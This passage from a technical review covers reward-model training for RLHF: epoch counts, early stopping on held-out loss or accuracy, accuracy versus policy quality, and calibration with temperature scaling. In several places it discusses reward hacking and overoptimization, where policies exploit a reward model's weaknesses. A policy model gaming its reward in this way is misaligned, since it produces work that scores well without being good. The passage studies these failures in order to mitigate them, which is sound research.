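| Singhal and colleagues, smallest dataset | 7 billion | 18,000 pairs | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1–2 | 2,250 to 4,500 |
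| Liu and colleagues, smaller model | 8 billion | 82,000 pairs | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 | about 640 |
| Liu and colleagues, larger model | 27 billion | 82,000 pairs | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 | about 640 |

(The updates are calculated from the batch sizes. The range for Singhal and colleagues depends on whether their stated batch size applies to each of two graphics cards or to both together.)

Two epochs in one recipe may move a model's weights less than one epoch in another. With Adam and its variants, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of updates gives a crude limit on how far each weight can move. That product is about 0.005 for InstructGPT's single epoch and about 0.003 for the two epochs of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

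### A controlled comparison

Malik and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of epochs by varying it and keeping everything else fixed. They did this while building RewardBench 2, as the first step in a project that trained 120 reward models.

Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, math and safety. In five of the domains, the reward model has to give the one correct answer a higher score than three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to test whether the model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

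Most of the runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used the institute's own preference data, 270,000 pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One set of runs replaced that data with the Skywork pairs, and another replaced the starting model with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The average scores were:

| Starting model | Preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
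|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two epochs beat a single epoch in four of the five rows, and three epochs never beat two. At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch made the model worse. Malik and colleagues concluded that training for more than one epoch can help, contrary to accepted practice, and they left the three-epoch setting out of their later experiments.

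Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Two of the team's reward models with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs scored 60.0 and 59.1. The benchmark is also fairly small, with 102 prompts in its smallest domain. By a rough calculation, the sampling error of one average is about 1.3 points, and the error of a difference between two models is probably similar. The Skywork and Qwen rows therefore show no clear gain from a second epoch. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points at the two lower learning rates are more convincing, as is the 5.8-point drop at the highest.

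The three learning rates turn out to fit a single pattern. Multiplying each learning rate by the number of epochs, in units of $10^{-6}$, and sorting the results gives:

| Learning rate × epochs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

Scores rise until the product of learning rate and epochs reaches about 6, then fall. The two runs with the same product, three epochs at the lowest learning rate and one epoch at the middle one, both scored 60.0. The simple theory of margin growth predicts a pattern like this, because in that theory the margin depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The exact location of the peak is uncertain, since these are only nine noisy scores from one dataset, but the product describes the results much better than the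 number of epochs does.

At the highest learning rate, the reward model scored lower after one epoch than it did at either of the lower rates. Repetition can't explain this, because the model had not yet trained on any pair twice. Perhaps the large updates fitted each batch too closely or damaged what the language model had already learned; we can't tell which from the benchmark scores. In either case, a developer who always trained for one epoch would have stopped too early at the two lower rates and probably too late at the highest.

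Later experiments by Malik and colleagues support training for two epochs less strongly than the sweep does. The researchers list the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data. Eight of these models trained for two epochs, but three of the eight are the winners from the sweep itself. Of the other fifteen, only five trained for two epochs. If a second epoch reliably improved reward models, more of the best ones should have trained for two.

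The benchmark also measures something different from InstructGPT's validation loss. Most of its prompts are unreleased questions from real users, not drawn from the training datasets, so a rise or fall in the score doesn't show whether a reward model has overfit in the strict sense. For example, after a second epoch, a reward model could be more overconfident about pairs like those in its training data and still be better at spotting factual errors in new answers. A higher benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a better policy, since PPO policies trained against several of these reward models performed nearly alike.

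### What an epoch count leaves out

The number of updates in an epoch depends on the batch size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scaled up the earlier Skywork recipe to 26 million pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In early experiments, they trained for one epoch in batches of 256. For the final models, they switched to batches of 10,240 and a constant learning rate. One pass over the 26 million pairs takes about 101,600 updates with the small batches and about 2,540 with the large ones. They saw no change in final performance from the new settings, which saved about 35% of the computation.

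With a dataset that large, most of the learning can happen early in the first epoch. In a preliminary run on 16 million pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model overtook the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on the average of six benchmarks after about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of one epoch. That is still three and a half times the size of the dataset that the first Skywork models trained on for two epochs. A developer with millions of pairs therefore has to decide whether to finish even the first epoch.

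Dataset size matters in the RewardBench 2 sweep as well. If the batch size was the same throughout, one epoch on the Tulu data had more than three times as many updates as one on the Skywork data. The best score on the Skywork data came after two epochs, rather than the six or seven expected if only the number of updates mattered. This may mean that repeating pairs is itself harmful. But the Skywork scores for two and three epochs differ by only 0.6 points, so the peak may not be real.

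The source of the labels may explain part of the disagreement between older and newer recipes. Human labelers produced the InstructGPT rankings, and they often disagreed with one another. GPT-4o labeled the Tulu pairs, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled about 73% of the first Skywork dataset. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. These labels follow a consistent rule, and the two answers usually differ a lot, so there is less noise to memorize. Each answer also appears in only one pair, not eight. A second epoch should therefore be safer than it was for InstructGPT. This explanation seems plausible to me, but testing it would require running the same epoch sweep on both human and machine labels, and Malik and colleagues' sweep used mostly or entirely machine labels.

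The learning rate schedule further complicates the comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and the planned length determines how fast it falls. With a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate is near zero at the end of a one-epoch run, but still at 75% of its starting value after the first epoch of a three-epoch run. A checkpoint saved at that point therefore differs from the final model of a one-epoch run, even though both have seen every pair once. Developers can use Verhoeven and colleagues' result to decide when to stop a run that is already under way, and Malik and colleagues' sweep to decide how long a run to plan.

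There is little evidence on how the best number of epochs changes with model size. Verhoeven and colleagues used models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the RewardBench 2 sweep covered only models with 7 billion and 8 billion. For their 70-billion-parameter reward models, Malik and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best on smaller ones. The first Skywork recipe halved the learning rate for its larger model but still trained it for two epochs. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but training them was less stable, and the team used the 6-billion-parameter model for all of its policies.

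## Stopping on held-out loss or accuracy

Fixing the number of epochs in advance ignores how a particular run is going. The usual alternative is to test the reward model on held-out pairs during training and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss or highest accuracy. This catches severe overfitting, but it is much less reliable for choosing between checkpoints with similar results.

### The procedure

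1. Divide the data by prompt into training, validation and test sets, so that all the pairs for a prompt end up in the same set. If a developer instead split the 36 pairs from an InstructGPT ranking at random, nearly every answer in a validation pair would also appear in training.
2. Every so many updates, save a checkpoint and compute its loss and accuracy on the validation set.
3. Choose a patience, which is the number of evaluations in a row without a new best result that will end the run.
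4. When the run ends, restore the checkpoint with the best validation result.
5. Measure that checkpoint once on the test set and report the result.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, define the stopping rule formally. If $v_t$ is the validation result at evaluation $t$, with higher values better, and $T$ is the patience, training stops at the first $t > T$ for which

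$$v_{t-T} \ge \max_{t-T+1 \,\le\, j \,\le\, t} v_j.$$

A tie does not count as an improvement. If the patience is three and the validation losses are 0.66, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.605 and 0.62, training stops at the sixth evaluation and the developer restores the third checkpoint. Without restoring it, the developer would have a model trained for three evaluations too long.

A developer can also finish the planned run without a patience rule and choose among all the saved checkpoints afterwards. This takes more computation but avoids stopping at a temporary plateau. Reward model runs are often short enough to make it practical.

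### HelpSteer3's choice of step 80

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such choice. The team, at NVIDIA, built a system in which one model answers a question, a second criticizes the answer and a third revises it. To improve the third model, they trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model to recognize good revisions. They paired each good revision twice, once with a revision that ignored the criticism and once with an unchanged copy of the original answer.

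They trained on 95% of the data and held out 5% for validation. One epoch took 94 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 10. They used the checkpoint from step 80, which had the lowest validation loss. Although the dataset was small, they did not try a second epoch, because earlier work, including the paper by Zhu and colleagues, had reported that Bradley-Terry reward models overfit after one. They therefore used validation loss only to choose a checkpoint within the first epoch.

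Five percent of the dataset's 3,274 original answers is about 160, which makes roughly 330 validation pairs. With so few pairs, the difference between steps 80 and 90 could easily be due to chance.

The team also used validation results to decide how to batch the pairs. Putting both pairs that shared a good revision in the same batch gave a slightly lower loss and a higher accuracy than separating them. Ouyang and colleagues grouped their InstructGPT pairs for the same reason.

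Wang and colleagues selected checkpoints of their text-generating models by output quality, using MT Bench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 grades answers. A reward model doesn't generate text, so they had to select its checkpoint by loss. Reinforcement learning against the chosen checkpoint, from step 80, fixed a problem in the revising model, which had been returning about 30% of answers unchanged. This doesn't show that step 80 was better than step 60 or step 90, because testing that would have required training a policy against each.

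### An early rule based on the gap between losses

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used held-out loss to control overfitting without stopping training early. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, and a reward model learned from their choices. The researchers held out $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37%, for validation and penalized large weights. They tuned the penalty so that the validation loss stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss.

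The rule suits a reward model that keeps training as new comparisons arrive, because such a run has no natural end. But it limits only the gap between training and validation loss. A model with a training loss of 0.68 and a validation loss of 0.75 satisfies the rule despite predicting worse than random guessing, while a better model with losses of 0.40 and 0.62 breaks it.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

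Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly. If every margin has size 1, the average loss is 0.61. If every margin grows to 3, the loss rises to 0.95, although accuracy is still 70%. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.85, and above a margin of about 1.8 it is higher than the loss from random guessing.

In a real run, rankings and margins change together. Here are four invented checkpoints:

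| Checkpoint | Pairs ranked correctly | Size of every margin | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| B | 70% | 1 | 0.61 |
| C | 72% | 2 | 0.69 |
| D | 71% | 3 | 0.92 |

A developer who selects on loss keeps B, and one who selects on accuracy keeps C. With a patience of one, the developer who selects on loss would end the run at C, before reaching D.

The better choice depends on how the developer will use the scores. In best-of-N sampling, C's better rankings help and its larger margins do no harm. In PPO with a fixed KL penalty, C's larger scores also weaken the penalty, but the developer can correct that by dividing them by about 2.1. This also lowers C's loss to 0.59, which is better than B's. In this example, selecting on loss would therefore discard better rankings because of a scaling problem that is easy to fix.

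Loss is also sensitive to extreme errors. If a reward model misranks one pair in 500 by a margin of 20, that pair alone adds 0.04 to the average loss but lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work that traced rising validation loss to a few such errors, while accuracy held steady or improved. These errors matter if the policy can find similar answers.

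Accuracy has a drawback as a stopping signal, because it changes only when a pair switches from right to wrong or back. It can stay flat while the margins on misranked pairs are shrinking toward zero. Apicella and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on small networks trained on 26 tabular datasets. They measured how far the selected checkpoint's test accuracy fell short of the best in the whole run, as a percentage of that best. These are the 95th percentiles, close to the worst cases, for models trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss and a close relative of the Bradley-Terry loss:

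| Data | Method | Selecting on loss | Selecting on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Finish the run, then choose | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Tabular | Stop after 20 epochs without improvement | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Images | Finish the run, then choose | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Images | Stop after 20 epochs without improvement | 18.3% | 3.0% |

Held-out accuracy was a better guide than held-out loss for choosing among all the checkpoints, but on the tabular data it was worse when it was also used to decide when to stop training. The researchers did not test language models and warn against assuming that the results carry over. Still, the tabular result is a reason to let a reward model finish its planned run before choosing a checkpoint by accuracy.

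### How large a difference has to be

A validation set is a sample, so its results vary by chance. If a reward model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 70% accuracy, that is about 2 percentage points on 500 pairs and 0.5 on 10,000. If two checkpoints are tested on separate sets of 500 pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 2.9 points, which is larger than most of the differences developers want to detect.

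Comparing checkpoints on the same pairs is less noisy, because a set that happens to contain many difficult pairs lowers both scores. Only the pairs that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up a fraction $d$ of the $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Suppose a later checkpoint corrects 30 of the earlier one's mistakes on 500 pairs and makes 20 new ones. Its accuracy is 2 points higher, with a standard error of 1.4, so the improvement could be luck. If the checkpoints still differed on a tenth of the pairs, detecting a one-point improvement at two standard errors would take about 4,000 pairs if both were tested on the same set, or about 17,000 pairs each if they were tested on separate sets.

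Held-out loss becomes noisier as the model grows more confident. In the earlier example, the standard error of the loss on 500 pairs rises from 0.02 when every margin is 1 to 0.06 when every margin is 3. The loss curve can therefore become more jagged late in training, when the developer is looking for its minimum.

All these figures assume independent pairs. Five hundred pairs taken from InstructGPT's rankings of nine answers would cover only about 14 prompts and contain far less information than 500 pairs from different prompts. A developer with data like this should calculate the standard error across prompts rather than pairs.

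Choosing the best of many noisy results also makes the winner look better than it is. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses this selection bias as a known problem in choosing checkpoints. If ten checkpoints are equally good and any two of them differ on 50 of 500 pairs, the highest accuracy will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The procedure therefore needs a separate test set.

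### Similar losses, different policies

More held-out pairs reduce the noise, but they don't show whether the best checkpoint on those pairs will also be the best target for a policy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, where they rebuilt the simulation of Gao and colleagues with open models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters. The policy (1.4 billion parameters) and the proxy reward models (7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion) came from Pythia, a family of small language models.

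The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained every proxy for five epochs, and the proxies reached validation accuracies of 60% to 75%. For each setting, they trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the training pairs.

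The researchers then optimized against each proxy separately. Among the 44-million-parameter proxies trained without label noise, validation loss did not predict which ones would be overoptimized in best-of-N sampling. The proxy with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. (The study's main subject was combining the five proxies' scores, which worked better than using any one of them.)

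This evidence is limited. It comes from five models whose losses differed only slightly, so any relationship would be hard to detect. Overoptimization was also hard to observe in this setup without label noise, and the models came from separate runs rather than from checkpoints of one run. But a developer choosing between neighboring checkpoints faces the same difficulty, because their losses are also nearly equal.

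The loss could miss the difference because it mostly measures performance on ordinary answers, while the outcome of best-of-n sampling depends on the few that the proxy scores highest. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. A held-out set of 2,000 pairs contains only 4,000 answers, so an answer extreme enough to rank first among 12,500 would appear in only about one such set in three.

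### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested accuracy with a wider range of reward models. They trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of gold model and proxy. They measured each proxy's accuracy on the prompts and answers of RewardBench. They also optimized a policy against it, using best-of-1,280 sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and calculated

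$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized against the proxy and $\pi^*$ one optimized in the same way against the gold model. A value of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing.

Accuracy and this measure had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Wen and colleagues also checked how often the most accurate proxy gave the best policy. For each gold model, they divided one by that policy's rank, then averaged the results, which gave 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. The score would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy, and about 0.31 if one of the nine proxies were picked at random. So accuracy helps, but the most accurate reward model often doesn't produce the best policy.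 The PPO correlation is also unstable. It was 0.48 when they measured it again without a penalty, in a follow-up on KL penalties.

These correlations probably overstate how useful accuracy is for choosing a checkpoint, because flipping different shares of the labels produces reward models that differ enough in quality to be easy to tell apart. In an experiment reported in an appendix, the team divided the training data into ten parts and trained one reward model on the first part, another on the first two, and so on. These models resemble checkpoints saved at equal intervals during one epoch, apart from the learning rate schedule. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well for them than for reward models of different sizes. The team suggests that the accuracies of the models trained on different amounts of data may have been too similar.

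Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict in an idealized case. Suppose that the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. They solved for the relationship numerically, but it also has an exact form:

$$\text{share of the score gain that is real} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

(Here $\pi$ is the number, not a policy.) At 70% accuracy, about 35% of any gain in the proxy's score is a gain in true reward. At 75% the share is half, and at 80% it is about 65%.

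In this idealized case, true reward never falls, however hard the policy optimizes. The experiments did not always match this. Under heavy best-of-N sampling, gold scores hardly declined with one gold model, but with another they declined for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracies. The decline seems to depend on which answers the reward model gets wrong, and accuracy measures only how often it is wrong.

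### A test with human voters

The gold models in these studies are themselves reward models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments instead. They used each of nine well-known reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and one picked at a random rank became the rejected one. They then trained each copy on its reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on a fixed set of pairs without sampling new answers during training.

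The researchers put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so people would choose the best over the worst about 56% of the time. The starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly lower than that, although the differences were within the margin of error.

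Of the measures the team compared, accuracy on 16,038 earlier human comparisons from the same website best predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and that interval doesn't account for the team having picked the best of many measures. Much of the correlation may also come from Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which had the highest accuracies and produced the two best policies. Some of the same researchers built both models. The project's online summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists accuracies on the harder prompts. Using those accuracies, the correlation is 0.71 across all nine models and 0.28 without the two Athene models.

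The same list shows that a difference of a few points in accuracy can be misleading. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 62.4% and gave a policy that scored 1176. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had an accuracy of 59.1%, but its policy scored 1200, and the confidence intervals of the two policy scores do not overlap. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favors longer answers, had an accuracy of 59.8%. Selecting on accuracy can't remove a bias toward length if the people who label the held-out pairs share it.

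Frick and colleagues found that the correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy on its worst categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. A developer could also compare checkpoints by their weakest category, but the results would be noisier. If 500 pairs are split evenly across five categories, the standard error for each category is about 4.6 points.

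Newer studies also find that benchmark accuracy is an unreliable way to choose between good reward models:

- The similar PPO policies of Malik and colleagues came from reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2. Performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different families of base model, whatever the reward model's score.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used one training recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily give better policies, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.
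- In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers preferences that vary from person to person, the rank correlation between benchmark results and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. It was at most 0.14 for two competing benchmarks. The reported values fit a ranking of only six reward models, so they are very uncertain.

The *Accuracy Paradox* study of 2024 went further, reporting that moderately accurate reward models can produce better policies than the most accurate ones.

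### Held-out pairs from the policy's own answers

Many preference datasets contain answers from older or weaker models, whose mistakes may differ from the policy's. To test the reward model on the kind of answers it will have to score, a developer can sample several answers per prompt from the policy, have people label pairs of them, and use these pairs as the validation set.

Wen and colleagues tried a version of this by building validation sets with answers from one model at a time, including the Llama model they used as the policy. For PPO, the policy's own answers predicted the outcome slightly better than RewardBench's original mix (a correlation of 0.65 against 0.61). For best-of-N, they predicted it worse (0.64 against 0.75), and answers from three other models all did better. These differences are small compared with the variation between samples, except perhaps the original mix's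 advantage in best-of-N.

Measuring validation loss on preference pairs drawn from the policy may not be enough. Coste and colleagues used pairs from the policy before any optimization, and validation loss still failed to identify which proxy reward models would be overoptimized. This is perhaps because two random answers from the starting policy are usually both ordinary, whereas optimization leads to unusual ones.

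The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt by gold score and built validation pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most useful pairs contained a top answer and a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N. The researchers suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so telling good answers from very good ones matters more.

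A more direct test is to run best-of-N sampling with each checkpoint and measure the quality of what it selects. This does not require new samples for every value of $N$. Coste and colleagues used a formula that covers them all with one set of $M$ answers per prompt. Sort the answers from the lowest reward model score to the highest, and let $q_i$ be the true quality of the answer in position $i$. The expected quality of best-of-$N$ is then

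$$\sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\; q_i.$$

With four answers and $N = 2$, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If quality falls as $N$ grows, the checkpoint is already vulnerable to overoptimization.

The difficulty is knowing the true quality of every answer, though a program can check answers in mathematics and code. Frick and colleagues checked 32 answers per prompt this way, all from the same model. On a set of programming problems, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew. But these curves of answer quality against number of candidates predicted the human votes less well than simple accuracy on human comparisons did. The researchers point out that overoptimization may be less of a problem with DPO than with PPO, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers.

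For open-ended questions, someone has to judge the answers, and each checkpoint may select different ones. Comparing two checkpoints directly reduces this work, since people need to judge answers only for the prompts on which the selections differ. Those prompts should resemble the ones the policy will train on. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of PPO results as they rewrote more of the validation prompts, even when the rewriting preserved the meaning.

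## Stopping on calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often labelers agree with its rankings. For example, among held-out pairs where the model gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance of being preferred, labelers should prefer that answer 80% of the time. If they prefer it only 65% of the time, the model is overconfident. Long training widens the score margins between answers, which raises the predicted probabilities whether or not the rankings improve. Growing overconfidence is a poor signal to stop on its own, because a developer can often correct it after training, and a checkpoint with badly inflated margins may still have the best rankings.

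This definition applies to pairs of answers, because a single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning on its own. A developer has to fit an extra calibration layer to know how likely a single answer is to be correct, for example when deciding whether to block it (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

### How to measure calibration

For a pair with margin $m$, the model's confidence in its ranking is $\sigma(|m|)$, which lies between 50% and 100%. Nobody can check an 80% prediction on one pair, because the ranking is simply right or wrong. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, therefore borrowed a measure from research on classifiers, the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts $n$ held-out pairs by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ and averages the gap between confidence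 and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_k) - \text{average confidence}(B_k)\,\big|.$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 66% | 9 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 74% | 11 |
| 90–100% | 200 | 96% | 86% | 10 |

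The ECE is 7.2 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots the same table, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, but the points in this example fall below it because the model is overconfident.

Many preference datasets always list the preferred answer in the same position. If a developer bins these pairs by the predicted probability that the answer in that position is preferred, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin and the diagram is useless. Binning by the model's confidence in its own ranking avoids this, but that confidence is never below 50%, so the diagram covers only the upper half of the probability range. The diagrams in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) cover only half the range for this reason.

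The Brier score needs no bins. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first answer in pair $i$ wins, and $y_i$ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A model that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better. Some papers add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well the model separates good answers from bad ones.

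### Two checkpoints with the same accuracy

Return to the reward model that ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and suppose that further training triples its margins without changing any ranking:

| | Every margin 1 | Every margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Confidence | 73% | 95% |
| ECE | 3 points | 25 points |
| Brier score | 0.211 | 0.274 |

The first checkpoint would pass any reasonable limit on calibration error, and the second would fail. The same is true for the Brier score, since the second checkpoint's 0.274 is worse than the score from predicting 50% every time.

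When every pair has the same confidence $c$ and the accuracy is $a$, the Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2.$$

The first part is 0.21 for both checkpoints. The second part, which penalizes wrong confidence, is 0.001 for the first checkpoint and 0.064 for the second. The second checkpoint therefore fails the criterion only because of the size of its margins.

### What temperature scaling can repair

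Temperature scaling divides every margin $m$ by one number $T$, so the predicted probability becomes $\sigma(m/T)$. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs. In the example, $T$ is 1.18 for the first checkpoint and 3.54 for the second. Dividing by these values makes the two checkpoints identical, with a margin of 0.85 and a confidence of 70% on every pair.

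Temperature scaling fits only one number, $T$, so there is little risk of overfitting the held-out pairs. The developer can then divide all the reward model's scores by $T$. For an overconfident model, this acts like a stronger KL penalty in PPO, so a developer who tunes the penalty by trial and error may already have corrected uniform overconfidence without measuring it.

Temperature scaling can't repair a wrong ranking, because dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident about some inputs and not others. Suppose half the pairs are about mathematics and half are about style, and every margin is 3. The model ranks 95% of the mathematics pairs correctly but only 70% of the style pairs. The best single temperature lowers the confidence to 82.5% on every pair, which leaves the model underconfident about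 mathematics by 12.5 points and overconfident about style by the same amount. The ECE is still zero, because all the pairs fall in one bin and the two errors cancel.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025) found this problem in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They treated each score as the predicted chance that the language model would reach the right answer, and estimated the true chance by having the language model finish the solution many times from the same point. A leading small reward model had an ECE of 10 to 28 points on a standard set of mathematics problems, depending on which language model wrote the solutions. On harder competition problems, unlike those it was trained on, its ECE was 24 to 51 points, mostly because it was overconfident.

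Temperature scaling worked when the reward model overrated nearly everything, as it did with the weakest language model on the standard problems. It typically failed on the competition problems. Retraining the reward model's final layer to predict the measured chances of success gave better results, and it let the correction depend on the question and the step. This reduced the ECE to 15 points or less on the standard problems and below 10 on the competition problems.

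### Stop early or correct afterwards?

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* for correcting calibration after training. They divide a classifier's held-out loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part that the best possible adjustment of the predicted probabilities would remove, and refinement error is the part that would remain. When they trained an image classifier, the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither.

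"Rethinking Early Stopping: Refine, Then Calibrate" recommends fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after scaling. The developer then applies that checkpoint's temperature. This gave lower test losses on several kinds of data and model. The paper also proves that, for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, calibration error and refinement error (the loss that remains after ideal recalibration) are lowest at different penalty strengths. Bradley-Terry training is logistic regression on score differences, so the argument should carry over to reward models, although the paper does not test any.

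The four invented checkpoints in the previous section have scaled losses of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.60. The rule keeps C, the most accurate, and ranks D second, although D's unscaled loss was by far the worst. In real data, margins differ from pair to pair, so the scaled loss also reflects whether the model is more confident on the pairs it gets right, which accuracy does not measure.

If calibration error grows while the scaled loss keeps falling, the developer should keep training and correct the scores later. A rising scaled loss means the model is losing information about which answers are better, and changing the temperature cannot restore it. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models seem to have reached this stage, because their held-out accuracy fell by two to three points between the first and third epochs. In the RewardBench 2 sweep, by contrast, benchmark scores rose in the second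 epoch at the two lower learning rates, so a limit on raw calibration error might have ended those runs too soon.

No published study seems to have tracked a reward model's calibration from epoch to epoch, so we don't know how much of the overconfidence from extra epochs is uniform and therefore easy to correct.

Some uses other than ranking require calibration. Park and colleagues used predicted chances of success to decide how many answers to sample per question, up to 64. The uncalibrated reward model overestimated these chances so much that the system sampled only about one answer per question on the standard problems. The weakest language model got 23% of them right, compared with 48% with all 64 samples. After calibration, the system sampled about 41 answers per question and got 46% right.

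### SWE-RM and reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence that calibration matters for the policy comes from coding. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for coding agents, which are language models that work through many steps to fix a reported problem in a software project. These reward models score one attempt at a time instead of comparing pairs. They learn from automated test results to answer yes or no to whether an attempt solved the problem. The score is the probability of yes divided by the combined probability of yes and no. If a reward model is calibrated, 70% of the attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed.

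The team began with two early reward models, called verifiers A and B. Using either one to pick the best of several attempts raised the share of solved problems by almost the same amount, 4.7 points for A and 4.5 for B. In reinforcement learning, however, training against A produced steady improvement, while training against B became unstable and collapsed.

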